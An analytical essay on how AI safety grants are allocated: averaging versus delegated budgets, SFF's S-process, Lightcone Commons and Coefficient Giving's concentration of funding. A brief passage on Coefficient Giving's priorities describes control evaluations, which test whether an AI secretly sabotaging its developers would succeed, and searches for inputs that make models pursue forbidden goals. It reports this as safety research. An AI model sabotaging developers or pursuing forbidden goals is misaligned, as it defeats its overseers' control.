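A recommender evaluates grants on a funder's behalf. Suppose a funder with $2M appoints Maya and Leo, the two researchers who disagreed about deception, speed and much else, as recommenders. They score three projects on how much good each would do with $1M.

| Project | Maya | Leo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 5 |

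Averaging puts Y first, although it is nobody's favourite, and leaves X and Z tied for the second $1M. If Maya and Leo each get $1M to spend, Maya funds X, Leo funds Z, and Y gets nothing.

If the scores are accurate, delegation wastes money here. Suppose the funder instead gave Y its full $1M and split the rest evenly between X and Z. Maya and Leo would each value that portfolio at 6 + 5 = 11, compared with 10 for the delegated portfolio. They would both gain if each moved half of their budget to Y, but neither gains by moving alone. If Maya did so while Leo kept all his money in Z, her total would fall to 8.

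The case for delegation therefore depends on reasons to distrust the averages. One reason is that people use scales differently. If Leo doubled his scores to 0, 12 and 20, the averages would become 5, 9 and 10, and Z would come first. The delegated grants would stay the same, because they depend only on how Leo compares the projects with one another. Another reason is that recommenders who expect a funder to average their scores have an incentive to exaggerate.

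A low score may also reflect unfamiliarity. Leo may give X a 0 because he has never understood the theory behind it. His ignorance then counts as evidence against the project under averaging but not under delegation.

Delegation does much worse when recommenders think a project is harmful. Suppose Leo scores X at −10 and Maya scores Z at −10. Both projects now average 0, so a funder who averages would pay for Y and keep the other million. Maya and Leo, spending separately, would still fund X and Z, even though each of them thinks the two projects together are worthless. This problem is related to the unilateralist's curse.

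### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, delegates budgets through a procedure called the S-process. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the S stands for "simulation" because participants can simulate where the money would go under different choices.

1. Organisations apply. To be sure of an evaluation, an applicant first needs someone with a separate, faster budget to approve a "speculation grant".
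2. The recommenders declare conflicts of interest and vote on whether to exclude a colleague from a decision. This matters when, as in 2025, Soares is a recommender and MIRI is an applicant.
3. For each applicant, a recommender draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and the shape in between.
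4. The recommenders discuss their evaluations and revise their curves. They vote on which topics to discuss.
5. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values the next dollar that person directs.
6. The algorithm hands out the money in small steps, for example $1,000 at a time. Each step goes to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and on to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
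7. The funder sees the result and can change the final amounts.

A developer of the software described some of these steps in a reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. One display shows where recommenders disagree most, so they can spend their meetings on those cases. The developer also said the software doesn't allow a curve to rise. A recommender therefore can't indicate that a theory group would achieve nothing with $1M but a great deal with $5M, although this may be true of some agendas.

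Delegation and averaging differ less when the funder uses the curves. Suppose the scores in the example are the values of the first dollar, and the value of each additional dollar to a project falls steadily, reaching zero at $1M. The funder trusts Maya and Leo equally.

| Total budget | Procedure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8M | Delegated | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| $0.8M | Averaged | $224,000 | $353,000 | $224,000 |
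| $2M | Delegated | $727,000 | $545,000 | $727,000 |
| $2M | Averaged | $647,000 | $706,000 | $647,000 |

With the larger budget, Maya gives X $400,000, after which she values another dollar for X less than the first dollar for Y. She and Leo then share the cost of Y. Delegation favours each recommender's pet projects most when money is short.

Applicants can also get more money under these curves by asking for more. If a recommender stops funding at a value of 5, a project whose value starts at 10 and that could use up to $200,000 gets $100,000. If the applicant persuades the recommender that the project could use up to $1M, with the same starting value, it gets $500,000.

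The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system tends to fund what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant but can't stop it. In 2024, two of them disowned a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, and it stayed on the list.

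SFF has also tried averaging its recommenders' curves. In 2025 it had twelve human recommenders, six in a main track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom. It added a "synthetic mean" recommender that averaged all their curves, weighting each person equally. About a tenth of the $34.3M went through this average. FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 that way. MIRI got $1.56M from the freedom track and nothing from the average. This doesn't prove that most recommenders disliked MIRI, because other recommenders may have funded it first.

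Applicants can't easily predict how much they will receive. In 2024 MIRI received $54,000, about a thirtieth of its 2025 total, although at least two of the three people on the freedom track were the same in both years. MIRI's needs and requests may have changed, and most of the 2025 money depended on matching donations from others. Tallinn also decides late how far to trust each recommender. SFF had estimated that the freedom track would direct $2–4M in 2025, but it directed $14M.

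### What recommenders complain about

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, looks back on four rounds as an SFF recommender. He is still positive about the process overall, but he has sometimes spent several times the roughly 30 hours that SFF tells recommenders to expect. The 2026 round had more than 200 applications, so 30 hours would allow less than nine minutes for each. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", since nobody can keep so many applications in mind at once. He also objects that the value of a dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he doesn't know how to avoid this without complicating the process further.

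Another recommender from the same round was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). He likes the basic idea, because people with different perspectives each get their best projects funded and the donor gives up little power. But he complains that the curves often didn't match what recommenders believed. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7M, and the recommender changed some of them after the critic objected. A colleague who thought he might be that recommender said the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism as a whole. The critic also found many faults in the software and thought recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money would last and whether another funder would step in. He guessed that SFF's grants still achieve more than half of what a better system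 could with the same budget.

The organisers corrected some details. They said recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50, and they divided up the detailed work. Funding decisions take five months, but speculation grants provided over $8M in April and May 2026 to applicants who couldn't wait.

Misdrawn curves are a serious problem for a procedure meant to preserve disagreement. If Maya draws a curve she doesn't understand, her budget goes to projects that neither she nor Leo would have chosen. A funder could guard against this by showing each recommender the grants her curves imply and asking whether she would defend them.

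### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons in summer 2026 to make the S-process available to any donor. He aims to hold a round every three months and expected the first to distribute $15–25M. His tentative list of donors totaled about $24M, including $10M from Tallinn if others gave as much, and about $5M from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures.

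The platform's evaluators rank the projects they would fund and say how much they would give each one before moving on to the next. Donors can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and set an amount for each in the same way. For example, a donor who trusts one evaluator, Maya, the most can follow her recommendations until the next one seems no better than that of another evaluator, Leo, and then follow both.

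When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving away $10M and wants a project to get $100,000, while another is giving away $2M and wants it to get $150,000. They share the first $100,000, paying about $83,000 and $17,000, and the smaller donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Without such a rule, each donor has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice.

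Habryka estimates that a donor who delegates to an evaluator she already trusts could decide in two or three hours. He suggests about ten hours for a donor who has to choose among unfamiliar evaluators by reading their evaluations and watching their debates, and about 50 for one who wants to pick projects herself. Ten hours is enough to compare how people argue, but the donor will still have trouble telling a persuasive evaluator from a reliable one.

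Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. If $20M went through the seven evaluators confirmed at the launch, they would earn $400,000 in total, or about $57,000 each if the money were split equally. Paying evaluators should help with the shortage of time at SFF, and they can ignore applications outside their subjects. But the fee gives them a reason to recommend spending now instead of waiting, and to tell donors what they want to hear.

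The platform could eventually give donors the track records that alignment lacks. Donors can see almost all the evaluations before they commit money. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, evaluators may also publish their recommendations and how much of each recommendation donors funded. After several years, a donor could look up what happened to the projects Maya favoured. But the record will be incomplete if evaluators with embarrassing recommendations choose not to publish them.

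The platform has since decided its first round of grants, and Lightcone Commons has published a report on them. It is too early to judge the evaluators' choices by the projects' results, because the projects have only just received the money.

The evaluators are also less varied than you might expect from their number. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book together, and Soares and Mowshowitz were both SFF recommenders in 2025. If a project gets support from both SFF and Lightcone Commons, that support may therefore come from the same few people. The platform has no veto, so a donor can still fund a project that most of the others consider dangerous.

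### One team's judgment

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, relies mainly on its own staff. When it was still Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas, described in *TAIS RFP* (2025). Stars mark the staff's favourite areas, and daggers mark those where proposals must meet a high standard. Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

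One starred area is "control evaluations", which test whether an AI secretly trying to sabotage its developers would succeed. One team of researchers plays the AI, and another tries to get useful work out of it without letting it do damage. Another starred area is the search for inputs that lead models to break their developers' rules. The staff want cases where a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal, because they expect ordinary mistakes to disappear as models improve. They also care more about inputs that cause this by accident than about deliberate attacks.

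These preferences come from a threat model in which capable AIs pursue goals of their own. An applicant who thinks that ordinary mistakes are the main danger can still apply, but few of the preferences will count in their favour. They can at least learn this, and the reasons for it, from the guide before applying, whereas SFF's applicants have to guess what a changing group of recommenders will like.

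In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a much larger grant to Resolution, formerly Sequent, a research organisation that wants to use AI to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108M in base funding and a further $52M that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution hopes either to make alignment progress that people can be more confident in, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

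The $160M grant to Resolution is more than four times as large as SFF's entire 2025 round. A single team can make a grant that large quickly and attach conditions to it, which suits an agenda that needs many researchers before it achieves anything. The organisation's staff can also create projects that nobody has proposed. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a student side project with no permanent full-time staff. That project became MATS, which now trains around 100 new alignment researchers at a time. But if the team is wrong about Resolution, no second recommender can direct part of the money elsewhere. The base funding includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers, but Resolution will choose who receives them.

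### Matching the procedure to the disagreement

| Situation | Procedure that suits it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators share a goal and a threat model but judge quality differently | Averaged scores | Differences in how people use the scale |
| Evaluators hold rival threat models, or know different fields | Delegated budgets | Passing over projects that everyone considers good |
| A project needs a very large grant, a quick answer or a founder | One team | Nobody corrects the team's mistakes |
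| Some evaluators think a project is harmful | Discussion, then a majority vote | Blocking useful but unusual projects |

If five people with the same threat model score an experiment 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, most of the spread is probably error, and the average will be more accurate than most of the individual scores. If Maya gives a theory project 10 and Leo gives it 0 because their threat models differ, the average of 5 reflects neither person's view. Giving each of them a budget lets Maya fund the project without Leo having to change his mind.

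A funder can combine the procedures. She could let recommenders spend most of the budget separately and keep a fifth for projects that they rate highly on average, which would often get Y funded. SFF's synthetic mean does something similar with about a tenth of the money. She could also require a majority vote for the few proposals that any recommender considers dangerous.

### Where most of the money comes from

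Differences between procedures matter less when most of the money goes through one of them. The table gives rough estimates, in millions of dollars, of what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and what they expected, as of mid-2026, to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
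| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Six smaller funders, including Lightcone Commons | about 30 | about 60 |
| Total | about 555 | about 1,790 |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total. Its expected share for 2026 falls to about 56% because other funders are growing faster, although its own giving is expected to more than double. The figures are uncertain. They count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and the 2026 figure for Longview doubles what it had directed by June. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out grants it didn't make public.

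The organisation also funds global health and other causes. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025 and may now direct that much to AI safety alone.

Coefficient Giving is trying to attract more donors, and reports that it directed more than $100M from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). These donors make the field less dependent on Good Ventures. But if they delegate grant decisions to the same staff, they don't add a second opinion about which agendas deserve money.

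### What a dominant funder does to the field

Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agenda. If only one funder is large enough to pay for it, one good agenda in five gets nothing. With three such funders judging independently, fewer than one in a hundred gets nothing. The smaller funders can't support the expensive agendas that a large funder wrongly rejects. In 2025, together they gave less than the $160M that Resolution received.

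*An Opinionated Review* says that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, has supported some great people but spent too much on evaluations, interpretability and academic work that won't help with superintelligence. It blames the funder's reliance on credentials and other visible signs of merit, and recommends hiring people who can judge conceptual research directly. The Resolution grant weakens this complaint, since much of that agenda is theory.

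A dominant funder can also change which opinions people hear. Suppose that half of 100 research teams think area A is more promising and half prefer area B. The main funder marks A as a priority, and half of the teams that prefer B switch to A to get grants. A newcomer who counts projects now sees 75 teams working on A and 25 on B, although nobody has changed their mind. If the funder then takes A's popularity as evidence that it was right, it is mistaking the effect of its own preference for independent support.

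Researchers may also avoid saying things they think the funder would dislike. Critics including Habryka have accused the former Open Philanthropy of avoiding people who might embarrass it and of leaving grantees to guess where the limits were. Habryka isn't a neutral observer, since he said his organisation couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy and he now runs an alternative. But a researcher with only one possible employer and one possible funder has a reason to be careful even if both would welcome criticism.

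Coefficient Giving's staff have a reasonable defence, because they have to respect the wishes of the donors whose money they spend, and they have too few people. By one rough estimate from early 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says it regularly rejected or delayed promising proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them. A rejected applicant often can't tell whether the staff disagreed with the agenda or never looked at it closely.

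The review suggests that Coefficient Giving publish a list of projects its grantmakers think are good but its main donor doesn't want to support. Other funders could then see where the funding gaps are, and researchers would know that a refusal was not a judgment of their ideas. Funders and newcomers can also ask researchers privately what they would work on with unrestricted funding.

### When donors' budgets fall together

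Many of the newer donors got their money from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and when a company such as Anthropic goes public, its employees can sell their shares and donate the proceeds. In September 2026, Stan reported Alexander Berger's projection that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, compared that to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

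In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its planned support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, from $175M to $1 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to rising expectations of future giving by Good Ventures and others. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that both organisations also lowered their standards for grants that year, with GiveWell cutting the return it requires by a quarter and Coefficient Giving by half. The post attributes the increase largely to AI wealth, though the announcement doesn't say so. If AI shares fell sharply, both organisations could raise their standards again, and projects that had only just qualified would lose support at the same time.

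Suppose five donors each plan to give $100M next year, and each has a 20% chance of having to halve that. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance that all five cut at once is about one in 3,000. If all five hold mostly AI shares, it is close to one in five. The expected total is $450M in both cases, so an organisation that looks only at expected income won't notice the difference.

None of the three procedures protects against this, because they only divide the money donors have. A donor with AI shares could sell some early and put the proceeds into a reserve for grants. She would give up some money if the shares kept rising, but the organisations that scrutinise AI companies would depend less on those companies' success.
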